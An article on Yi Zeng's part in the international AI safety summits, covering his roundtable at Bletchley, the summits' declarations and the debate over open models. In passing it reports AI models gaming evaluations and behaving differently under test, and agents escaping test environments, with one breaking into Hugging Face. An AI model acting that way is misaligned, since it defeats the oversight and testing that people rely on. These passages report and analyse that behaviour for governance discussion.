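# Yi Zeng at the AI safety summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

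## Yi Zeng and the summit series

Yi Zeng (曾毅) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher and a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is not the US-based AI safety researcher of the same name. In November 2023 he chaired a roundtable at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the first intergovernmental meeting on the safety of advanced AI. In February 2025 he spoke in Paris around the AI Action Summit, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley.

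The second meeting took place in Seoul in May 2024. India hosted the fourth in 2026, and Switzerland is to host the next in 2027. Governments convene the summits and negotiate the resulting texts, but they also invite companies, universities and campaign groups. Zeng attended the Bletchley summit as an academic.

### Zeng's posts

Zeng's record in AI governance goes back at least to May 2019, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released a code of ethics for AI. The academy's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) credits him as lead drafter. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined in the release, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). One clause, published more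 than three years before ChatGPT, encouraged continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) and of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named Zeng to a new advisory body on the international governance of AI. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile by the British research programme Responsible AI UK, also lists him as a member of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization and of the board of China's National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI. The UK government did not explain in its summit papers why it chose him as a chair. His posts make the choice easy enough to understand, though, since he was a Chinese scientist with standing at home who already worked with international bodies and had written about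 the risks of very advanced AI.

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their safety. The UK launched the first one at Bletchley, and other governments followed. By September 2024, Zeng was signing himself director of a similarly named body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), as he did in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024). Beijing-AISI describes its work as risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance, which is close to what the foreign institutes do. But it is supervised by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to a description on the site of the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, and is not China's national representative body. China presented a separate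 organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

### The Security Council briefing of July 2023

Zeng's best-known statement before Bletchley came on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. The UK held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the meeting that Britain would host world leaders that autumn for a summit on AI safety. The British hosts had therefore heard Zeng's views three and a half months before he chaired a session at Bletchley.

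Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng briefed the Council before its members spoke. The United Nations' official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, includes a version of Zeng's remarks. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, published his full text the next day as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

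Zeng argued that existing generative AI processes information and seems intelligent but has no real understanding, so people cannot trust it as a responsible agent in their decisions. He therefore said that AI should not take over diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, or directly make decisions that destroy human life. It should also never pretend to be human, and he objected to chatbots that produce phrases like "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He argued that weapons that use AI need "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control, which is not possible if, for example, the system overloads its operator's attention. He held that humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

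Zeng also told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the short term, he said, people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI itself has no understanding of life or death. The long-term danger is superintelligence, because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding such reasons might take decades. His group's preliminary research suggested that people might first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

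Zeng's long-term argument is a familiar worry in AI safety, that a system much more capable than people would need some reason to leave them unharmed. His short-term argument is weaker, because he named a vulnerability but did not explain how it could lead to extinction. His rule on nuclear weapons suggests one way, that a deceived official with the authority to launch them could do so, but he did not make the connection himself.

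Zeng closed by asking the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, and he called for the United Nations to take the central role in a global framework.

Zeng spoke as an expert, while China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke for the government later in the meeting. Zhang called AI a double-edged sword, asked countries to put ethics first and wanted developing countries to have equal access to the technology. The UN's summary of his remarks does not include anything about extinction. Still, the state-run newspaper Global Times published Zeng's text on 19 July, which suggests that the authorities had no great objection to it. The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, complained in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* that nobody had distinguished today's narrow AI from general AI and superintelligence, but granted that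 Zeng had at least mentioned superintelligence.

### Who was in the room

The UK convened the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to agree next steps on frontier AI, its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the governments and organisations that attended, but no individuals. From China, it lists the Chinese government, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Some politicians disputed the decision to invite China.

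The two days had different guest lists. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), day one consisted mainly of eight roundtables that mixed ministers, company staff, campaigners and researchers. Zeng chaired the one on unpredictable advances in AI capability. On day two Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts. The small group produced a plan for governments to help test new models before release. Leaders of ten countries and the EU took part, along with ten companies, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China nor any Chinese company among them.

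The hosts published a list of points from each roundtable on the same day, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after discussing the points with the chairs. Outsiders had no transcript of the roundtables.

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed to its main text, the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies in response and to meet again in 2024. The declaration was not binding, and the governments recognised that their approaches might differ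 with national circumstances. That flexibility probably helped China and the United States agree to the same text.

Bletchley also led to a standing role for Zeng. The countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. It was led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, with an advisory panel of national representatives. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* names Zeng as China's nominee, a formal national nomination that he did not have for his place at Bletchley. Many of the other countries sent civil servants or government advisers.

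The Seoul summit was smaller, and South Korea and the UK ran it together. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as it had been at Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which supported creating AI safety institutes. In an annex, they set out their ambition for an international network to advance the science of AI safety. China was not part of this group, as shown by the full texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

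At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for "severe" AI risks, such as a model that gives meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons or that can evade human oversight. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list China among the signatories, but it confirms that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and that China "engaged in" the day's discussions on AI safety. The regulatory news service MLex reports the same on both points in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Neither source explains why China did not sign.

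### From safety to "action"

The French hosts changed the event's name and much of its subject. CSIS's analysis of the Seoul summit had already reported, citing officials, that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. The summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, as Laura Caroli reports in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and its themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France. The final statement still included "safe, secure and trustworthy" among the seven adjectives it used to describe what AI should be (DW, 2025).

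Extreme risks were discussed mostly at the side events, around 100 of which accompanied the summit over some ten days. There, Bengio and others talked about loss of control over frontier AI. Caroli regarded the official programme as a retreat, and many of the civil society groups that had liked Bletchley were disappointed. Others thought the change was overdue. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a "safety" rhetoric centred on existential threats, although they too called Paris a missed opportunity for global governance. The official agenda in Paris left less room than Bletchley's for the extinction risk that Zeng had warned the Security Council about.

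| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | China | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1–2 November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Seoul Declaration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, ministers | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes | No | No |

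"Yes" for Bletchley means that the country agreed to the declaration, whose published text ends with a list of the countries represented instead of signatures. The Bletchley declaration is the only one of the four texts that all three governments supported.

The US and the UK declined to sign the Paris summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. The UK objected that it contained too little. A government spokesperson said that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports the same two concerns.

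The Law Gazette pointed out that Washington gave no official reason, so any account of its motives is partly inference. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech is consistent with those reports. He told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned against authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance, and Caroli took this as a hint at China. Neither government gave China's signature as its reason for declining.

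### Evidence on Zeng's part

Official records are the firmest source for what Zeng did at the summits, but they cover little. They establish that he chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. The points published under his name as chair came from a group discussion and are not attributed to individual speakers, so they cannot be taken as his own opinions. For Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the participants but names no individuals. The academy employs many scientists, so its presence does not confirm that Zeng attended.

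People who report Zeng's remarks choose what to include and how to word it. The Security Council meeting offers a way to check how much that matters, because both the UN's summary and Zeng's full text are public. The two agree closely on extinction, superintelligence and nuclear weapons, with small differences in phrasing. Most of his other reported remarks have no full text to check them against.

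Zeng's own texts, including the 2023 briefing and the September 2024 article, are the best guide to what he thinks. In the article, he again wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He has also signed joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but he shares their wording with the other signatories. Assessments by other people, such as the Millennium Project's note on the Security Council, show how observers received him, but they are poor evidence of what he said in a closed session unless the writer was there.

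## What the official records show

The most detailed official record of Zeng's part at Bletchley is a list of seven points from Roundtable 2, "Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability", which he chaired on 1 November 2023. The UK government had set the roundtable's remit in its programme of 16 October: sudden "leaps" in ability as developers scale up their models, new forecasting methods, and the implications for future AI development, including open-source models.

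### The seven points

The UK government published the list the same day. Its first point is that frontier AI systems could already do far more than many people had predicted only a few years earlier.

The second point is that as investment grows, future systems will very likely continue to surprise people in ways their creators did not necessarily predict or intend. The text does not explain the link to investment, but the usual explanation is that money pays for larger training runs. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as training grows, but they find it much harder to predict which abilities will appear.

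Third, models can gain abilities by connecting to other systems. A model that only writes text becomes far more capable when a user lets it browse the web, run code or send email. There are 1,023 ways to choose one or more tools from a set of 10, and over a million from a set of 20. Nobody can try every combination before release, and people will build some of the tools only afterwards.

The fourth point is that the benefits and risks of advanced AI come from the same properties. The group expected it to help solve problems in health, education, the environment and science. But a model that helps chemists find medicines could also help someone find poisons, so a developer cannot easily remove the danger without losing the benefit.

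The group therefore wanted developers to build and test new frontier models rigorously and in secure conditions, and not to skip or rush the tests because of the promised benefits. Testing may be the first time anyone finds out what a model can do, so until then it makes sense to protect the model from theft and keep it away from outside computers.

The sixth point concerns open-access models, which anyone can download and run. The group accepted that they help research and transparency, but nobody can withdraw one after its release. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model that a company keeps on its own servers, the company can change the model or switch it off, but it cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. This is the most persuasive of the seven points because it builds on the earlier ones. If some abilities come to light only after release, an irreversible release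 is much riskier. The group still asked only for an open discussion of the risks and benefits, not a ban.

In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank judged that this scepticism was "almost entirely aimed at Meta's Llama 2", an open-access model from that year. The UK's text names no company or model, so this is his inference.

The last point is that sharing evaluation tools is good but does not remove the risk, and that people must keep watching for new dangers. A test mostly finds what its designers thought to look for, so it is a weak defence against abilities nobody expected. Frank described the delegates as "relatively sanguine" about managing unpredictability through testing and more public oversight, which seems to overstate their confidence, given this warning.

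The remit included forecasting methods, but none of the seven points deals with them. According to the UK government's summary of the whole summit, participants did discuss new tools to forecast a model's capabilities before training. They also suggested that governments test models early in training and set standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise". The summary lists leaps in capability, along with misuse and loss of control, among the potential harms that participants considered particularly pressing.

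### The other seven roundtables

The first four sessions dealt with risks and the other four with what different groups should do about them.

| Roundtable | Chair | One of its published points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian innovation minister | The latest models make attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-access model after release |
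| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean communications minister | Near-term action may include a pause in some frontier development |
| 4. Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Known frontier AI threatens democracy and human rights |
| 5. AI developers | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Companies must improve their safety policies in months, not years |
| 6. National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
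| 7. International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and model evaluations |
| 8. Scientists | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | AI needs off switches that nobody can remove |

Four of the chairs worked for governments. Zeng was the only chair from a Chinese institution, and the other three from outside government worked for organisations based in the United States. On the second day, the UK government appointed only its own ministers as chairs.

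Participants in Roundtable 3 went furthest, suggesting that it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development while safety research continued. They thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They also thought a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it.

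The points from Zeng's session do not include a pause, and the strongest demand among them is for rigorous testing. The difference in subject does not fully explain this, because both groups were discussing risks and a pause would be one obvious response to abilities that nobody can foresee. Perhaps nobody proposed a pause, or someone did and it was left out of the summary, so its absence is not evidence that Zeng opposed one.

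His session also did not settle who should do the testing. Participants in Roundtable 5 wanted standard benchmarks from trusted outside bodies and said that company policies could not replace government regulation. Those in Roundtable 8 put the burden of proof on the companies selling AI. Zeng's group, however, was the most definite of the eight on open release. Participants in Roundtable 7 noted only that open-source models can spread quickly between countries, and the scientists in Roundtable 8 wanted people to discuss the question "but not too heatedly".

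### How much of the summary is Zeng's

The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, and the chairs reported back on a livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review*. The UK published the written points as chair of the summit and stated that they were not government policy. It discussed them with the chairs, which probably gave Zeng a chance to object to the wording, but this does not mean that he wrote or approved the text.

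The seven points leave out at least one thing Zeng said. He told Cui Jinyue (崔瑾玥) and Chen Zishuai (陈子帅) of the Global Times, for their article *首届AI峰会落幕* (2023), that in summing up the roundtable he had called for at least 40 countries to attend the next summit. The list also contains nothing about human extinction or superintelligence, although he had spoken about both at the Security Council less than four months earlier. It is therefore best read as evidence of what the hosts took from the session.

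### Did AI continue to surprise people?

Three years later, there is enough evidence to test the forecast in the second point. It was easy to satisfy because it had no deadline and no measure of surprise. A fair test needs a case where the outcome differed from what someone expected.

Yoshua Bengio's team had just finished writing the first full International AI Safety Report when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared early results for a model called o3. In a late note to the report, which the UK government published in January 2025, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an important test of abstract reasoning. Many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought this was out of reach.

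On the ARC-AGI test, o3 scored well above earlier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. A year earlier, the limit was less than 10 minutes.

That is roughly a tripling in a year, but the figures alone cannot show whether the rise was a surprise. They also provide little evidence about abilities that developers did not intend, since companies presumably wanted their models to get better at programming.

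The same edition of the safety report contains better evidence of unintended behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Developers are unlikely to have wanted this. It makes the roundtable's warning about the limits of evaluation tools more serious, because even a well-designed tool can fail if a model behaves differently under test.

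Forecasting has remained difficult too. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition published in May 2024, found no consensus on how to predict progress. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. By then companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so the forecast's condition of growing investment had been met. The o3 case and the trouble with testing suggest that the forecast itself was right.

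### China's seat on the report's panel

Zeng's longest-running official role in the summit process was on the panel advising Bengio on the safety report. On the second day at Bletchley, participants in one ministerial roundtable concluded that countries should nominate representatives to this panel, and China nominated Zeng. The interim edition of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025 both list him for China.

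The panel page in the 2026 edition lists the nominating countries, including China, but not the people they nominated. Zeng's name does appear in the report's author list, in a run of names that includes the panel members for India, Indonesia, Rwanda, the Netherlands and Singapore. He therefore almost certainly held China's seat for all three editions, and the name's position makes it very unlikely that this is the US-based Yi Zeng.

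A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first two editions, and the UK government's list of July 2025 still named a lawyer from the department. But the United States is not among the 29 nominating countries in the 2026 edition, and the report does not give a reason.

Panel members advise the chair on the report's content and are supposed to promote its findings at home. They helped shape the scope of the interim edition and then commented on the full draft, but for the 2026 edition they provided "technical feedback only". Bengio has final responsibility, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. Zeng's seat shows that Beijing was willing to put him forward and that he could comment on drafts, but not that he agrees with the reports' conclusions about, for example, loss of control.

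### Seoul, Paris and India

Attendance records after Bletchley are much weaker. The interim report, which names Zeng, was presented at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But the UK government's list of participants includes only organisations, even in the version updated three weeks after the event, so his attendance is unconfirmed.

Iolo ap Dafydd's *Paris AI Summit* (2025), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, includes a short interview with Yi Zeng in Paris, so he was at least in the city. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) outlines a week of events: a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, a cultural weekend, a forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February and the leaders' meeting on 11 February. It does not name the speakers, so it does not show whether he was on the official programme.

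CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, held an official side event on 11 February. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, does not list Zeng among the speakers. He would have been a natural guest, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a CnAISDA member and sent representatives. The speakers listed include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the meeting; and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risk. Zeng may still have been in the audience, as more than 150 people registered on site.

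*Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of Zeng's posts on the website of his research group, BrainCog, includes his work for international bodies but none of the summits. The list also omits his seat on the safety report's panel, which official documents confirm, so a summit's absence from the list is not evidence that he missed it.

The fourth summit, in India in 2026, featured the new edition of the safety report. Zeng's name appears in that report, but his attendance at the summit is also unconfirmed.

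## What Zeng argued in his own words

At Bletchley, Zeng wanted countries to link their AI safety institutes, questioned whether developers could go on releasing large models openly, and asked for more countries to be included. In early 2025 he wrote that safety work should outlast any one government, and he told a television reporter that companies can make AI both powerful and safe. A joint statement he signed, published the day before the Bletchley summit, was much more specific than these arguments.

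Only the 2025 essay on lasting safety work is a complete text by Zeng. A British trade publication quoted his Bletchley remarks about institutes and open models. His comments on the number of countries and on companies come from Chinese state media, whose editors may favour remarks that suit Beijing.

### A network of safety institutes

When Zeng reported back from his roundtable, the UK and the US had both just announced AI safety institutes. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he said every country should have something similar, "but that's not enough". He argued that the institutes also had to work together as a network "just to hold the hope" of dealing with unpredicted advances and failures.

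ITPro does not quote his reasons, but the subject of his roundtable suggests one. If nobody can try every use of a model before release, teams that test it in different languages and with different tools will find more problems than one team could. People in many countries also use the same models, so when one institute finds a failure, it soon matters to the others.

ITPro thought it was a bad sign that Zeng was still lobbying for cooperation after governments had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. But in the declaration, governments promised only to support an inclusive network of scientific research, which is a smaller commitment than a network of public bodies that test models together.

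Governments set one up a year later, without China. The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reported in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that some Chinese experts joined individual meetings there. Observers considered several explanations for China's absence. Bureaucracy may have kept it from setting up an institute in time, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US think tank IAPS, warned that Washington and its allies might be reluctant to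 include the Chinese government.

ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July 2024 two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for China to have an institute so that it could take part. China presented CnAISDA as its counterpart in February 2025 but was still outside the network in 2026, so the lack of an institute cannot be the whole explanation.

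The network also changed its emphasis in December 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. This is useful against the unexpected advances Zeng worried about, because a careless test can miss what a model can do.

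The main argument against a wider network is security. Testers learn how to break a model's safeguards, and some of their test questions concern weapons. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much transparency between evaluators as possible, but still advised withholding sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Friendly governments that need such limits among themselves would be unlikely to share everything with a rival. But security is a weak reason to keep China out of work on testing methods, because the network publishes those methods anyway.

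Zeng has since helped start AIR Net, an international research network on AI development and governance. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired its inauguration in 2025, according to the Liu Chao Lab. The network may help scientists stay in touch, but it does not give China a place among the government testers.

### Open release after Linux

Zeng told the Bletchley audience that his generation of computer scientists had benefited greatly from Linux and BSD, operating systems whose code anyone can read and change. With large AI models, he said, "we have to think about whether the paradigm for open source can continue". He worried that models with "very large uncertainties" would be open to everyone, and asked how anyone could prevent misuse. ITPro does not report him calling for a ban.

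The comparison with Linux helps show what has changed. A programmer can read the Linux code, find a flaw and publish a repair. An open-access model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can work out everything the model can do by reading them. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Old copies of Linux keep their flaws too, but these mostly endanger the people who run them, whereas an attacker can use a dangerous model to harm other people.

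At the same summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". He linked this to a stronger voice for developing countries, and the state news agency Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) also opened with that point. Wu was talking about AI technologies in general and Zeng about large models, so a government could follow both by publishing most models and holding back the riskiest, but neither man is reported to have made that distinction. The difference in emphasis suggests that Zeng was not simply repeating his government's position.

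Chinese companies have since released some of the world's most capable open-access models. Zeng does not appear to have commented publicly on them, so it is unclear whether his doubts extend to DeepSeek or Moonshot. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but also for better measures against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

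Some evidence supports Zeng's position. DeepSeek tested its own models and found that open-source systems are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). A US and UK government analysis that Webster quotes found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 also escaped from a British test environment in August 2026, but that is weak evidence about openness because agents from OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed, had escaped the month before.

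Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, takes the opposite view. In an internal memo he argued that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. Zhipu has a commercial interest in openness, but the argument also has practical support. After the escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion. More tightly restricted US models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

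In *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*, Fu Ying (傅莹) recalls Yoshua Bengio saying at a Paris side event that bad actors could misuse open-source AI, but that openness makes problems easier to find.

The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can benefit from open models, but a dangerous release would still be irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers and governments have no common standard for deciding how open a model should be, and proposes basing the decision on a risk assessment. This compromise seems a sensible answer to Zeng's question, but it depends on tests finding dangerous abilities before release, and his roundtable doubted that testers could always find them.

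### The joint statement of October 2023

Zeng had already signed a statement with stricter implications for open models. It came from the first IDAIS meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, which Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The statement has 19 signatories and appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

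The signatories made four main demands:

- **Registration.** Governments should require people to register the creation, sale or use of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.
- **Audits.** Independent outsiders should check the information security and model safety of frontier developers, who should also share their risk assessments with the authorities.
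- **Red lines.** If an AI system crosses a defined limit, its operators must shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers should show regulators that their most advanced models will not cross these limits, both during training and before deployment.
- **Money.** Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

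The shutdown rule is hard to reconcile with open release, which nobody can reverse. Taken literally, it means a developer should never openly release a model that might cross a red line. The signatories did not say this, and they evidently expected some open models to remain, since they asked for open copies to be registered.

A day later, Zeng's own roundtable brought out a weakness in registration. If a model's abilities can surprise its developers, they may not know it belongs on the register until they have built it. The demand for evidence during training helps, but only if the tests work at that stage.

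The statement also did not define the red lines. At the next IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories, again including Zeng, proposed prohibiting systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. They also proposed prohibiting systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

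The one-third target is easy to measure only if everyone agrees on what counts as safety research. A company could meet it by relabeling ordinary reliability work, without changing much. Still, a fixed share would make safety spending grow with the rest of the budget. Zhang Hongjiang, another signatory, said in September 2026 that global investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

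The English and Chinese versions differ in how strongly the signatories put the danger. In English, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text has 将 ("will") instead of "may". Zeng's name is under both.

### More countries, and the United Nations

Zeng told the Global Times that he wanted at least 40 countries at the next summit because truly inclusive cooperation takes the courage to listen to more voices and the openness to accept differences. He acknowledged that Bletchley had not been a purely Western meeting, but told Cui and Chen that only the UN was really suitable for the broadest and most inclusive governance of AI.

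The UK's written summary of his roundtable includes neither this call nor the call for a network, perhaps because the hosts kept to the session's assigned subject.

Forty countries would have been a modest increase on the 28 at Bletchley, and the UN has 193 members. Zeng's case for including many of them is partly that countries with little say over how companies build AI still have to live with it. In a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, he said that 90 percent of the content in large language models is in English and that models like ChatGPT therefore cannot represent local values, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025).

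Demanding agreements are usually harder to reach at larger meetings. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the tight focus and limited participation of the first two summits with Paris, where the French hosts widened both. Ministers at the smaller Seoul meeting agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, while Paris produced only a general statement. But the comparison is imperfect because the French hosts changed the subject as well as the guest list. China, one of the two leading AI powers, also did not join the Seoul agreement. For an agreement on frontier AI, including both powers probably matters more than whether 30 or 100 other countries join.

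Speed is a more serious problem for the UN. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University raised it in April 2026 at a panel on Capitol Hill in Washington, where Zeng also spoke. Xue said AI changes much faster than governance does, and that geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design effective safeguards together. He called the summits, UN efforts and regional initiatives fragmented and less effective than they should be, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

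Fragmentation is also Zeng's main argument for the UN. In September 2024 he criticised "small yard and high fence" approaches, a phrase associated with US technology controls, as a sign that governance was not inclusive enough. In 2025 he and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led a study with Wang and colleagues that proposed a UN-centred framework for AI safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater press attention. Even if the trend is real, it supports quick action at least as much as broad participation.

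Zeng's preference for the UN matches Chinese policy. In October 2023 Beijing published an initiative that supported discussing an international AI governance body within the UN framework. Three months earlier, Zeng had already asked the Security Council to give the UN a central role, so he was not just following that document. He has also said that preventing AI risks is not a contest for international influence, according to the World Internet Conference's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024).

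By late 2025 he had conceded part of the objection. In the Peking University lecture he described the UN as the only legitimate institution for representing all countries fairly, but acknowledged that it was inefficient and lacked resources. He said it should coordinate other efforts, not replace them. He warned that global AI governance was at risk of failing and wanted countries to agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of a single model of governance. This is more practical than his earlier position because a small group can develop a standard before the UN helps to spread it.

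### A process that no country owns

In January 2025, Zeng turned from who should take part to how the work could last. His short essay *The AI Safety Process* traces organised work on AI safety back at least to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. He writes that academics and companies began it and that governments now lead the summits, but "the change of governments causes uncertainties for the continuity of the efforts". He does not name a government, though Donald Trump returned to the White House that month and the UK had changed government the previous July.

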